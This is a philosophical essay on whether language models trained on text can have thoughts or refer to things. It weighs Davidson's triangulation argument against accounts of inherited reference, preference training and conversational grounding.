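At least one of Davidson's objections to the computers of 1990 has lost most of its force. He imagined asking a computer about flights and learning that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. He argued that the computer did not know this, because it knew nothing about flights or Turin and had no idea that Tuesday was a day. Similarly, a chess program can't try to win without some general idea of winning, rules and games. He thought that a system must contain much of the basic information people have before anyone can interpret it as believing anything, and that engineers could in principle add whatever was missing. A large language model contains a great deal of this information. Davidson also said that ordinary desires compete with one another and grow stale with repeated frustration, and it is much less clear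 that a chatbot has anything like such desires.

The rest of his argument goes against the model. When a chatbot explains why cows chew the cud, thought lies behind the explanation, because the model learned to produce it from text written by people who knew about cows. But the interrogator was in the same position when he had reason to believe that thought lay behind the answers and no reason to locate that thought in the machine.

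A text-trained model would fail the requirement even if someone led a cow past the computer, because the model responds only to text. If a farmer types that a cow has just gone past, the model responds to her sentence, and it would respond the same way if she had made the cow up. Davidson held that in the basic cases a response is to the nearest cause that two creatures share. The nearest cause the farmer and the model share is the text on the screen. The cow is further back in the causal chain, as the sun is when two people look at a table in daylight.

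Another objection is that the model has dealt only with sentences. Suppose people on a distant planet keep animals that look and behave like cows but belong to another species, and that by coincidence these people have written exactly the same text as we have. Engineers on the two planets could train identical models. If our model's word "cow" is about cows and theirs is about the other animals, the difference can only come from what the writers had encountered. A defender of the model can say that this is enough, because the model inherits reference from the writers. A follower of Davidson will reply that the example shows a difference between the two groups of writers but not between the models.

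Davidson argued that knowing a machine's program would not tell us what it thinks, or whether it thinks, so by his argument we could not avoid these problems by looking inside the model. He compared this to counting sheep when a few goats have slipped in and you are too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". You can still list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but you can't say anything general about them, such as that goats have horns. Similarly, we might use a list of physical states to pick out someone's thoughts one at a time, without having a rule that would cover the next one. On his view, we can tell whether a device has beliefs only by trying to interpret what it does as we would interpret a person, and that requires knowing how its words relate to things.

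### The missing programmer

Davidson said he was speaking only of computers he knew about, and his description of them fits language models badly in one respect. In his example, a programmer establishes what the words stand for and then supplies the connections between them. In *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, a Czech article on Davidson's theory of meaning and language models, Koťátko (2025) points out that a language model does not run on axioms or linguistic rules that a programmer has put into it. The model learned to connect "cow" with "udder" in pretraining, without an engineer telling it to, along with a huge number of other connections that nobody has ever written down.

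This helps the model to some extent, since Davidson required a thinker to have learned a great deal, and the model has. It is also harder to say whose thought the model's answer expresses than it was with Davidson's machine, whose programmer understood English and set it up to give sensible replies. The people who wrote the training text understood what they were writing, but most had no idea a machine would learn from it. The engineers did want the model to answer questions, but they may know nothing about cattle disease. When the model combines remarks from a thousand writers into a new sentence about a sick cow, it may be that nobody had that thought before.

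A critic can reply that dividing the programmer's work among millions of people doesn't give any of it to the machine, because the writers connected words with things, while training connected words with other words. If so, the programmer was just an illustration, and the negative case rests on the claim that a thinker must have learned from dealings with the world. Davidson's own wording makes it harder to exclude the model on that basis. Texts are part of the world, and the model's states trace back to squid through people who saw squid and wrote about them. Davidson would have to explain why "somehow" does not cover that route.

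### Present-day versions of the negative case

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough is a 2020 thought experiment by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages without ever seeing what they are about, then cuts in and pretends to be one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. In the survey *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes five standard positions and places Bender and Koller among those who deny that language models have any semantics.

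The end of the story no longer holds as a prediction about language models, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on the octopus failing. Swampman behaves exactly like the person it replaces, and Davidson still denied that it thinks. So nothing a model does in conversation, including its mistakes, counts for or against his argument.

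Murray Shanahan came close to Davidson's position in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He imagined Alice asking her friend Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and Bob saying that he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is asking, wants to tell her something, and could check his answer by looking at a map, asking someone or going there. The chatbot can do none of these things. Its underlying model has learned that "Burundi" is likely to come next, which according to Shanahan is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. If it were, learning that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would count as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

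Shanahan concluded that a simple chatbot can't take full part in our practice of calling things true and false, because it does not inhabit the world we share. People can consult that world to settle their disagreements, and he used the word "triangulate" for this. He noted that his point differed from that of Davidson, who had asked whether a creature could have beliefs without language. Shanahan wanted to know what else must be in place before a sentence in good English expresses a belief.

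Part of Shanahan's argument moved from the fact that a model predicts sequences to the conclusion that it knows nothing, which looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Shanahan later said he had not meant it that way. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he is interested in how people should use words like "belief", and does not claim to have discovered what models really are. People ordinarily use the word in situations where, for example, one person asks whether a pot is full of water and another goes over, looks in and reports back. A text-only chatbot can't go and look. Shanahan thinks that talk of belief needs fewer caveats as engineers add images, tools and finally a body. This agrees with Davidson's remark about degrees, but Shanahan puts more weight on what a system can do now than on how it gained that ability,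 so he would presumably have fewer doubts than Davidson about Swampman.

His comparison of a model to an encyclopaedia, which contains knowledge but knows nothing, has become a philosophical position, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call "bibliotechnism" in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. Against the objection that models write new sentences, they argue that even a new sentence can get its meaning from human text. They then raise a difficulty about cases where a model seems to refer to something new. They observe that philosophers who follow Davidson in tying beliefs and intentions to interpretation could respond by accepting that models have such states. So Davidson's general approach to the mind can support attributing beliefs and intentions to a model if we leave out his demand for a history.

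Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, that language models can't plausibly have these intentions, and that deferring to how other people use words can't make up for the lack. Davidson agreed that speakers must intend their hearers to interpret them in a certain way. But he held that intentions and meanings arise together and that both depend on triangulation, so he could hardly use a model's lack of intentions to prove that its words lack meaning.

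In *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, Cansu Akoğlan (2024) applies Davidson's essay on Turing to chatbots. She argues that language models learn only from linguistic expressions and so lack the experience of an outside world that using a language requires. She says we can't tell whether they think, and won't be able to, however well they do on Turing's test, until people can observe them in a shared world. She suggests that a robot with senses, or perhaps a multimodal model, might make this possible.

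Davidson gives her caution some support. He said that Turing's test was inadequate for finding out whether something thinks because it left out needed evidence. But he also wrote that "what we could not interpret is not thought", so on his view a permanent failure of interpretation would show that there was no thought. For a text-trained model, the missing evidence is also largely available, because we know roughly how engineers made it and what it learned from. If Davidson was right that thought needs a history of dealings with ordinary things, and if reading about them doesn't count, we already know enough to say that the model fails.

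In *Davidson's Triangulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Olena Astapova-Vyazmina (2026) goes further than Akoğlan, comparing artificial intelligence with Swampman and warning that it may remain a "semantic zombie" without a history and a causal connection to a shared world. One of her examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that reports picking up dirt. It can't distinguish dirt from soil, crumbs or hair, so there is no reason to think it intends to collect one and not another. The vacuum cleaner encounters dirt every day but has no concepts to apply to it. The example is useful mainly as a contrast with a text-trained model, which can explain the difference between soil and crumbs at any length but has never encountered either.

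Unlike Swampman, a real language model has a past, because people's writing shaped it. A true counterpart to Swampman would be an untrained, accidental duplicate of such a model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which attributes the meaning of a model's words to its designers' intentions, imagines this duplicate and denies that it would state any truths. Someone who wants to deny that a real model has thoughts has to show that its past is of the wrong kind.

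### Kuczynski's objection

John-Michael Kuczynski (2005) argues in *Davidson on Turing* that even if Davidson is right about causal links, he draws the wrong conclusion from them. Kuczynski agrees that passing Turing's test doesn't make a machine a thinker, and that some thoughts require contact with what they are about. He imagines Robo-John, a machine that behaves exactly like a man called John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. When John says "Plato was wise", a long causal chain connects him with Plato, but Robo-John refers to nobody when he says it. According to Kuczynski, this shows only that there are things Robo-John can't think about, and Davidson has given no reason to suppose that he can't think at all.

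Kuczynski's main example is a brain in a vat that gets the same stimulation an ordinary brain gets from the senses. It can't think about Socrates or water, but it can dream, and someone who dreams of unicorns is thinking. If you discovered that you were such a brain, you would have to accept that your idea of Plato was an idea of nobody. But you wouldn't have to say the same about your idea of a leg, Kuczynski argues, because knowing what a leg is only requires knowing what legs do. The brain could also be as good at mathematics as an ordinary person.

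He also suggests what such a mind might think. Suppose you see a cat called Toonces chasing a dog called Fido. Besides the thought about those two animals, you have a more general one, that there is a creature with pointy ears chasing a creature with floppy ears:

∃*x* ∃*y* (*x* has pointy ears and *y* has floppy ears and *x* is chasing *y*)

The symbol ∃ means "there is something", and a person can understand it without having met any particular cat or dog. Kuczynski argues that if we could remove all particular things and natural kinds from a thought in this way, a brain in a vat could have that thought without a causal connection to anything. He proposes that someone who believes in Turing's machine should say that it has thoughts like these. A defender of text-trained models could say the same, and accept that a model knows a great deal about how things of various descriptions are related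 but has no thoughts about any particular cow.

The best reply on Davidson's behalf starts from the fact that taking the names out of the formula still leaves words like "ears" and "chasing", and the field linguist needed to see rabbits to interpret words of this sort. Explaining "leg" by what legs do only moves the problem to "walk" and "stand". A speaker can learn any one of these words from the others, as a city child can learn "cow" from a book. But if none of them has ever been connected with anything outside language, it is hard to see what makes them about legs and walking rather than some other set of things related in the same pattern.

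The brain in the vat doesn't clearly help Kuczynski either. If a surgeon took it from a living person last week, it has a history, and Davidson can agree that it thinks. If it has always been in the vat, Davidson would treat it like the solipsist whose world could be any size, and deny that its states are about anything. Many readers will find that incredible, which counts against Davidson's conclusion but doesn't show which of his premises is false. Kuczynski also focuses on causal links and leaves out Davidson's argument about the concept of error. That argument implies that a brain that had never communicated with anyone would not understand that it could be wrong, and so would have no thoughts at all, not just none about Socrates and water.

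Kuczynski anticipates the objection that thoughts of every kind need causal contact. If that is so, he says, intelligence must be something other than the ability to handle thoughts with propositional content, because a copy of Einstein's brain in a vat is obviously not stupid. Davidson could accept this, since he already held that animals learn and discriminate very well without having beliefs. He could describe a chatbot as extremely capable and still deny that it believes anything. Whether to call such a machine a thinker would then be partly a matter of vocabulary.

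Mathematics is harder for Davidson to deal with. He stated the history requirement for "ordinary thoughts about ordinary objects", and there are no samples of the number seven to which a thought could be traced. He would probably answer that nobody could have only mathematical beliefs. But a text-trained model has also dealt with text, and the people who talk to it respond to the same text. If it meets the history requirement for anything, it should be for thoughts about words and sentences, such as the thought that a sentence on the screen repeats an earlier one. Davidson would still ask whether the model understands that such a thought could be false.

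## The case that training on human text supplies the social element

Hardly anyone alive can have met the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who died in 1932. People still write about him, argue about him and get things about him wrong, because those who knew him wrote about him and others passed his name on. A defender of text-trained models can start here. If other people's words are enough for someone to think about Peano, it is less obvious that a model falls short because it has nothing else. Spelled out, the argument is this:

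1. People connect their most basic words with things by triangulating, and human writing records the results of countless triangulations.
2. People also think about many things that they know only from what others have said or written.
3. They therefore need direct contact only with the things that their most basic words stand for.
4. Engineers train language models on human writing, and a model uses words much as the writers did.
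5. A model may therefore take over the connections that people made between words and things, without making any of its own.

The problem lies between the third and fifth steps. Someone who knows of Peano only from reading has still met other people, and her understanding of what she reads depends on such contact. A model would have to get even its basic words from text, so its defender needs a reason to think that a speaker could acquire all of its words this way.

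The conclusion also conflates two claims. One is that a model's output has meaning: when a chatbot produces "Peano was Italian", the sentence is about Peano, and it is true. The other is that the model means something by the sentence, as a teacher would when saying it to a class. Kripke similarly distinguished what a name refers to from whom a speaker has in mind when using it. Davidson accepted that the first claim can be true without the second, since he thought an interrogator could rightly take a computer's answers as meaningful even though the computer meant nothing by them. His requirement concerns thinkers, so a model would meet it only if the model meant something by what it produced. Most philosophers who defend inherited reference, in which a word stands for something because its user got it from others who already used it that way, argue only that the output has meaning.

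### A name from a book

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke who has read one sentence about Peano, which says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Kurt Gödel proved it, but Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano fits Gödel and he could not tell the two men apart.

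Ants wandering across the sand could leave a trail that looks like Luke's sentence, but the trail wouldn't be about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the difference lies in the history of Luke's word, which reached him through people whose use of it leads back to Peano. The same holds for words for kinds of things. In an example from Hilary Putnam, a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "This is a beech." She is wrong, so "beech" must already stand for beeches when she uses it. She relies on others, including experts, to settle which trees those are.

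Suppose engineers train a model on the article Luke read, and the model produces the same false sentence. Its word "Peano" also leads back to Peano, through the same article. A sceptic may object that a model has access only to the shapes of words, which don't determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these shapes have histories, which matter even if the user knows nothing about them. Luke is mistaken about the history of his own word, since he thinks it leads back to the man who proved the theorem.

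Luke still differs from the model. He has known people all his life and has probably watched someone prove something on a blackboard, whereas the model learned the words "person" and "prove" from text, just as it learned the name. He meant to use the name for whoever the article was about, and he wanted his friend to learn something. If his teacher tells him that it was Gödel, he can see that he was wrong and remember the correction next week, but typing the same correction to a chatbot does not change its weights. Luke's aims and his response to correction mostly affect whether he means something by his words. His experience of people and proofs affects what the words are about, and the model's defender will find this difference harder to explain away.

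Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends back messages from his brainwaves. Over time he learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." They suppose most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano.

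That reaction may have more than one source. Izzy exchanges messages with people who answer him, whereas nobody answers a model during pretraining. He also has a human brain, so readers may credit him with thoughts before asking what his words are about. Still, the example challenges Davidson's view. Izzy has dealt only with text, and anyone who denies for that reason that a text-trained model has thoughts about cows must also deny that Izzy has them.

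### How a word keeps its reference

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, works out the inheritance in more detail, using Kripke's account of names. Someone first fixes what a name refers to, as parents do when they name a baby in front of them. Each later speaker picks up the name from another, which creates a chain of communication leading back to the person named. Kripke added that a speaker who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his new use of it is not part of the chain.

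Koch assumes that models have no intentions, which seems to be a problem if using a name requires intending to use it as others do. He therefore asks what that intention is for. People mostly use names without thinking about it, so once they have learned a name, it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. But when they first learn it, something has to ensure that they will go on to use it as others did. An intention does this in people, and according to Koch, design does it in models, since engineers build them to use words as they are used in the training text.

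Names make up only a small part of what a model produces, so Koch extends the argument to words for kinds. Kripke suggested that people could fix the reference of "gold" by pointing to some samples and applying the word to whatever substance nearly all of them are made of. The word then passes along a chain as a name does. Koch thinks this account also covers "tiger" and "electron", and social terms such as "money" and "point guard". He does not show that it covers every word. For example, nobody fixed the meaning of "although" by pointing to samples.

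Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to the claim that models use words in just the same way as people. A model builds its representations from statistics about text, and a text model cannot see a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that his claim was about what engineers build models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that speakers can use a name without being able to recognise what it refers to, which was Kripke's original point. This is a good answer for "Peano", but less obviously for "red", which most people learn by being shown things, though blind people use it too.

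Gareth Evans proposed a rival theory of names to account for cases in which a name changes its reference although nobody meant it to. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. On Evans's theory, a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. Evans had beliefs in mind, but Koch suggests that a model's statistical data about the words surrounding a name could play the same role. If Peano is the main source of what people wrote using the name "Peano", the model's word refers to him on this theory too.

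Evans later distinguished producers, who know the bearer of a name and can add information about him, from consumers, who depend on what the producers have passed on. Everyone who uses Peano's name today is in effect a consumer, and a text-trained model would be one too. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has applied this account of naming practices to language models, along with Ruth Millikan's theory that a word's meaning depends on its function, which is roughly the effect of its earlier uses that led people to keep using it. Because both theories concern words in an established practice, they offer a way for a model's output to have meaning even if the model has no thoughts.

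All these accounts need the connection with things to survive training. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that this is a further claim, because the connection might be lost as content passes from perceivers to speakers, then to texts, and then to statistics about texts. Leighton thinks we can describe what models contribute to conversation without settling whether the connection survives, but someone who wants to use inherited reference to meet Davidson's requirement has to settle this.

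In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* Samuel Wheeler argues that the chain does break, because training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, where it makes no difference that Kant meant something by his sentences. Wheeler still holds that a chatbot's output can be true or false, because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences. He imagines sharing an email account with his son, also called Samuel, and receiving messages there from their bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message would refer to one of them, although nobody at the bank would have either in mind. Likewise, a thermostat that shows the right temperature displays a truth without intending anything.

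Wheeler's comparison with counting seems too weak for his purpose. A count of "and" would be the same whatever the books were about, but what a model learns about "Peano" depends on what people wrote about Peano, which depended partly on Peano himself. Part of Wheeler's evidence is also poor. He asked ChatGPT how it works and cites its answers against Koch, but another answer he prints describes training as preserving the causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers.

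Wheeler and Koch both give design an important role, but their accounts should have different implications for a base model, which engineers train to continue any text, true or false. On Koch's account, the names it produces refer as usual. Wheeler's account gives less support for that conclusion, because nobody has yet built the model to state truths. Neither argues that the model means anything by its words, and Wheeler says that whether ChatGPT understands a query is irrelevant to whether its sentences are true.

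### One world or two

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi agrees that language models produce real language, but thinks that each builds a world of its own from the relations among words. She writes that a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. If she is right, training on human text does not give a model's words any of the connections that ours have with things.

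Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, answers her with an argument that Davidson published in 1974. Davidson attacked the idea that people might have conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience, so different that they in effect live in different worlds. He proposed identifying schemes with languages and asking whether there could be a language we couldn't translate into ours at all. He thought we would have no reason to regard it as a language. Even to discover that its speakers disagree with us about something, we would have to translate most of what they said, which means treating them as talking about the things we talk about.

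Denson applies this to chatbots' mistakes. We can tell that a chatbot has invented a book only because we take most of its output to be about real books and authors. He concludes that its words are about our world, the only one there is. He also doubts Fazi's example, since a model trained on enough Mediterranean writing might connect "mare" with childhood summers just as well as most English speakers do.

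This argument works against Fazi, who accepts that the output is language. It is weaker against someone who denies that, because Davidson's argument shows only that if something is a language, it is about a world we share. Davidson's interpreter also has to work out beliefs along with meanings, while Denson leaves belief out because people manage to interpret a chatbot without supposing that it believes anything. He thinks the writers' beliefs help explain why we can do this, though he denies that they carry over to the output sentence by sentence. He argues that the output is about our world, but leaves open whether the model has any view of that world.

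### Davidson on crowds, learners and conventions

Davidson's own writings conflict with the inheritance argument in three places. Koch relies on the fact that a model uses words as people do, but in *Externalisms* Davidson argues that using words as others do isn't enough to use them correctly. His example is sunflowers, which all turn the same way but have no concepts and so can't misapply one. He also asks why anyone *ought* to go on as others do. Other people can punish a speaker who doesn't, but punishment teaches her only that they dislike what she did. For the same reason, Davidson denies that a teacher's corrections are enough to give a learner the idea of error. On this view, designing a model to stay in line with its training text would produce conformity without understanding. This is a serious objection to the claim that the model means something by its words, but Koch can accept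 it because he never makes that claim.

Davidson holds that when a child learns a basic word, the learning process gives the sound its meaning for the child. What anyone else means by it is irrelevant, even if the teacher thinks she is passing on a meaning the word already has. Suppose the teacher has mistaken fake cows for real ones and uses them in her first lessons on the word "cow". A follower of Kripke could say that the child's word refers to real cows, as long as the child intends to use it as others do, and that the child is wrong about the fakes. For Davidson, the word as the child uses it must apply to those first examples, whatever the teacher's neighbours think.

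The disagreement about models depends on a prior disagreement about how children's words get their meaning. If Davidson is right about children, the meaning of a model's word "cow" depends on what training connected it with, which for a text model was other tokens. The model's defender can correctly reply that Davidson was discussing words that people learn by being shown things, and that a text-trained model learned none of its words that way. But then the model has none of the words that Davidson thought must come first.

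Davidson did describe a chain of his own, in which every teacher once had a teacher, back to a stage at which nobody was more a teacher than anyone else. Unlike Kripke's chain, where only the people who fix a name need to be in touch with its bearer, Davidson's requires someone to show each new learner the things that basic words stand for. The learner must also be ready to see those things as alike, since Davidson thought we learn our first words for things we could already tell apart, and could not learn them from creatures very unlike ourselves. He allowed that one hearing of a word might be enough, provided the teacher was indicating the right thing at the time.

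The third difficulty comes from Davidson's 1986 essay *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*. The title is a line spoken by Mrs Malaprop in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*. She means "a nice arrangement of epithets", and audiences understand her, although no convention gives "epitaphs" that meaning. Davidson concluded that learned conventions don't explain communication. A hearer starts with expectations about how a speaker will use words, which he called a prior theory, and revises them into a passing theory as she talks. He wrote that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a clearly defined structure that people first acquire and then apply.

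Lepore and Ludwig describe the dispute that followed, in which Davidson insisted that knowing a shared language is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication, and the philosopher Michael Dummett replied that, if so, Davidson had undermined his own approach to meaning. Davidson's essay partly weakens the inheritance argument. Pretraining gives a model an enormous record of how people have used words, which resembles a very good prior theory, but Davidson thought that what a speaker's words mean on an occasion depends on how she intends her hearer to take them. The essay also removes a possible objection to the argument, that models don't belong to our speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether models can refer depends on whether they belong, but on Davidson's view nobody has to share a community's conventions to be understood, so a model's lack of intentions would be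 a bigger problem than its lack of membership.

### Whether deference can replace intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a student like Luke can refer to Peano, but deny that picking up a word from a community is enough. Suppose a woman called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes an animal is stuck there, but everyone else can see it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, what "bat" meant depended on her intention. The community's usage couldn't determine which meaning applied, because it includes both.

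Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word. Marks on a page have endless possible interpretations, so a speaker has to latch on to one set of conventions to use them with a particular meaning. Sita does this if she has a concept of the animal, associates it with the word "bat", and the concept explains why she says what she does. She doesn't have to think about conventions. Speakers sometimes defer to others instead. If Sita overhears the sentence and reports it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, her word means whatever the speaker's did. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider such cases rare, and they follow Kripke in thinking that deferring itself takes an intention.

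Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that a model can't have even these undemanding intentions. Tokenizers divide text for efficiency, not by meaning. The same list of numbers stands for "bat" in both senses. A network of the same type can learn from proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its tokens as words. People who find the output meaningful are, in effect, pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and so giving it what the two call "ersatz meaning". Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't think this is foolish, because someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and is told that a bat can, will learn something by taking "bat" to mean the animal.

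The best reply in defense of the output has two parts, the first of which concerns ambiguity. A model starts with the same numbers for "bat" in every sentence, but attention then revises them using the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite experiments in which the different senses of a word form separate clusters inside a model. Readers can use the surrounding words too. "Kim won't eat the kiwi" could be about a fruit or a bird, but the sentences before and after it usually show which. Where they don't, the output is ambiguous, which is a much smaller defect than being meaningless.

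Koch also argues that people are free to take an old name and start a new practice with it, so whether they continue the old one depends on what they intend. A model has no such freedom, and its design keeps it to the practice in its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that Sita's intention settled what she said even when the context pointed the other way, and that nothing in a model could do that. But this only shows that a model can't mean something different from what its words would ordinarily mean in that context, not that the words mean nothing.

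Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with photocopying. They agree that a copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. They argue that a model is different because training would have produced the same weights if people had written exactly the same text in a language with wildly different meanings. That is true, but a photocopier would also have produced the same pages if Carson's words had meant something else, so insensitivity to meaning can't be what deprives an output of meaning. A model does write new sentences, which a copier doesn't, and the case for their meaning depends on Koch's argument that individual words keep their reference in new combinations.

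Whether models have any intentions is less certain than either side assumes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the answer Sita would give to a question about the New York subway in terms of her beliefs and memories, and the answer a model would give in terms of tokens and probabilities. The blogger anotherpanacea objects in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. This shows that describing a model's machinery can't rule out intentions, but it gives no reason to think the model has any.

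The case for inherited reference is fairly strong for the words a model produces, at least for names and words for kinds, but much weaker for the model itself. Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot to write to her vet about a sick cow, reads the letter and signs it. The word "cow" in the letter refers to cows, and the farmer means what she has signed. On Koch's account, the word already referred to cows before she read the letter, but the account doesn't imply that anyone had yet told the vet anything.

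## The case that feedback, conversation and images complete the triangle

If the farmer dislikes the chatbot's letter to her vet, she can tell it that the cow has stopped eating altogether, and the next draft will be different. The people who wrote the training text never respond to the model in this way. A defender who finds inherited reference too weak may therefore look for Davidson's second creature among the people who do respond: the raters who judge a model's answers in post-training and the users who talk to it afterwards. If the farmer also sends a photograph of the cow, she and the model have something besides words to respond to.

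### Feedback from raters

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that post-training can tie a model's internal states to the world. They start from theories about how brain states represent things. On these theories, the firing of certain neurons represents an edge because edges usually cause it, the rest of the brain uses it as a sign of edges, and its function is to indicate edges. Functions come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and learning can give a neuron a function in a similar way. Functions also explain how a state can be wrong. When a drawing makes people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there, the neurons that fire are failing to perform their function.

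A model's states depend on cows by way of the people who wrote about cows, so the causal part of the theory is easy to satisfy. The function is harder, because pretraining favours whatever helps to predict tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human preferences adds a function that concerns the world. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more accurate one. A common method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

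−log σ( β × [ log(P(*a*) ÷ P₀(*a*)) − log(P(*b*) ÷ P₀(*b*)) ] )

Here *a* is the answer the judge preferred and *b* the one it rejected. P is the probability the model now gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The number β sets how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start P and P₀ are equal, so the quantity is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of *a* and halves that of *b*, with β at 1, the quantity falls to about 0.22.

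Suppose one answer says that a cow has four stomachs, and the other says that it has one stomach with four compartments. A judge who knows some anatomy picks the second. Over many such pairs, training strengthens the internal states that help the model give accurate answers. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, training strengthens these states because they carry information about things such as cows, so carrying this information becomes their function. The states keep this function even when the model gets things wrong, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

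Jumbly Grindrod objects that post-training contributes little to what makes these models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system needn't be impressive to have states that represent the world, since many simple animals have them. They also accept a surprising consequence. Two models could have identical weights, one through preference training and the other through an extraordinary coincidence in pretraining. States that got their content from preference training in the first model would lack that content in the second, even though both models would answer every question alike. Davidson would have little reason to object to this, since he denied that Swampman had thoughts.

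The argument is weaker where it relies on the judges. The formula refers only to which answer someone preferred, not to cows or to truth. If judges often choose the more confident answer, training strengthens whatever produces confidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem in their example by stipulating that the judges care only about accuracy, and they limit their conclusion to subjects where post-training has emphasised accuracy.

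They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can have this effect in narrow domains. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that track who holds each square. When they altered these states so that one of the opponent's pieces became the player's own, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. Predicting text can therefore produce states that track something other than text. But nobody corrected Othello-GPT or talked to it, so in Davidson's terms it is like a lone animal that has learned to tell things apart.

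### What correction leaves out

Post-training looks somewhat like a teacher correcting a pupil, and Davidson denied that punishment or correction is enough to give a pupil the idea of error. In "Externalisms", he adds that when teacher and pupil go on differently, the difference leaves room for the idea of error in the pupil's mind as well as the teacher's. But he says "how that room gets filled it is probably beyond our powers to tell." He meant this to apply to children, who do get the idea, so the remark does not show that correction can't lead a model to it. Anyone who uses it against models has to find a difference between a model in post-training and a corrected child.

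A child who calls a horse a cow hears the teacher say "no" and can look from the teacher to the horse. In preference training, the model never receives the judge's verdict as an input it could respond to. It produces two answers, and an algorithm uses the verdict to adjust the weights so that one of them becomes more likely in future. Davidson wrote that it would not count as triangulation if no signal passed between the two observers, and here none passes from the judge to the model.

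Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need such a signal, because they are not trying to show that models think. They say they attribute no conception of truth or falsity to models, so their argument is compatible with Davidson's remark. Neurons that respond to edges can misfire without any concept of a mistake being involved, and post-training might make a model's states capable of error in the same way.

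### Conversation with fixed weights

In a conversation, the correction does reach the model, because it becomes part of the context. People have found that models can pick up a task from a few examples in the context, which counts against the objection a sceptic may raise that the model learns nothing because its weights stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave models a few colour words paired with points in a numerical colour space, so that "cyan", for example, went with (0, 100, 100). The task was to match colour words with points in the same way, and success depends on what the colours are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such examples can select patterns of activity inside the network that serve the task, without any change to the weights.

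Fixed weights are a poor reason to dismiss the exchange. A man who can no longer form lasting memories may accept a correction, use it for the rest of the conversation and forget it by the next morning, but we would not infer that he had failed to understand it. Davidson could answer that the man learned to talk among people and things long before his memory failed. That objection concerns the model's history rather than what happens in the conversation.

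Whether the two sides really respond to each other is partly an empirical matter. People in conversation constantly check that they have understood, by asking what the other person meant, saying "I see" or correcting a misunderstanding. Researchers call this grounding, and earlier research had found that language models do little of it. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared two large collections of chats between people and language models with a collection in which one person played the assistant to another, in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They used a language model to label each message and checked its labels against a sample they had labelled by hand.

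Users of the language models clarified something in 6 per cent of their messages, and the models did so in 2 per cent of theirs. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models. In conversations between two people, the person seeking help asked 1.7 times as many as the assistant. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their messages when the assistant was a model, compared with 3 per cent when it was a person. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their replies, and human assistants did so in 5 per cent.

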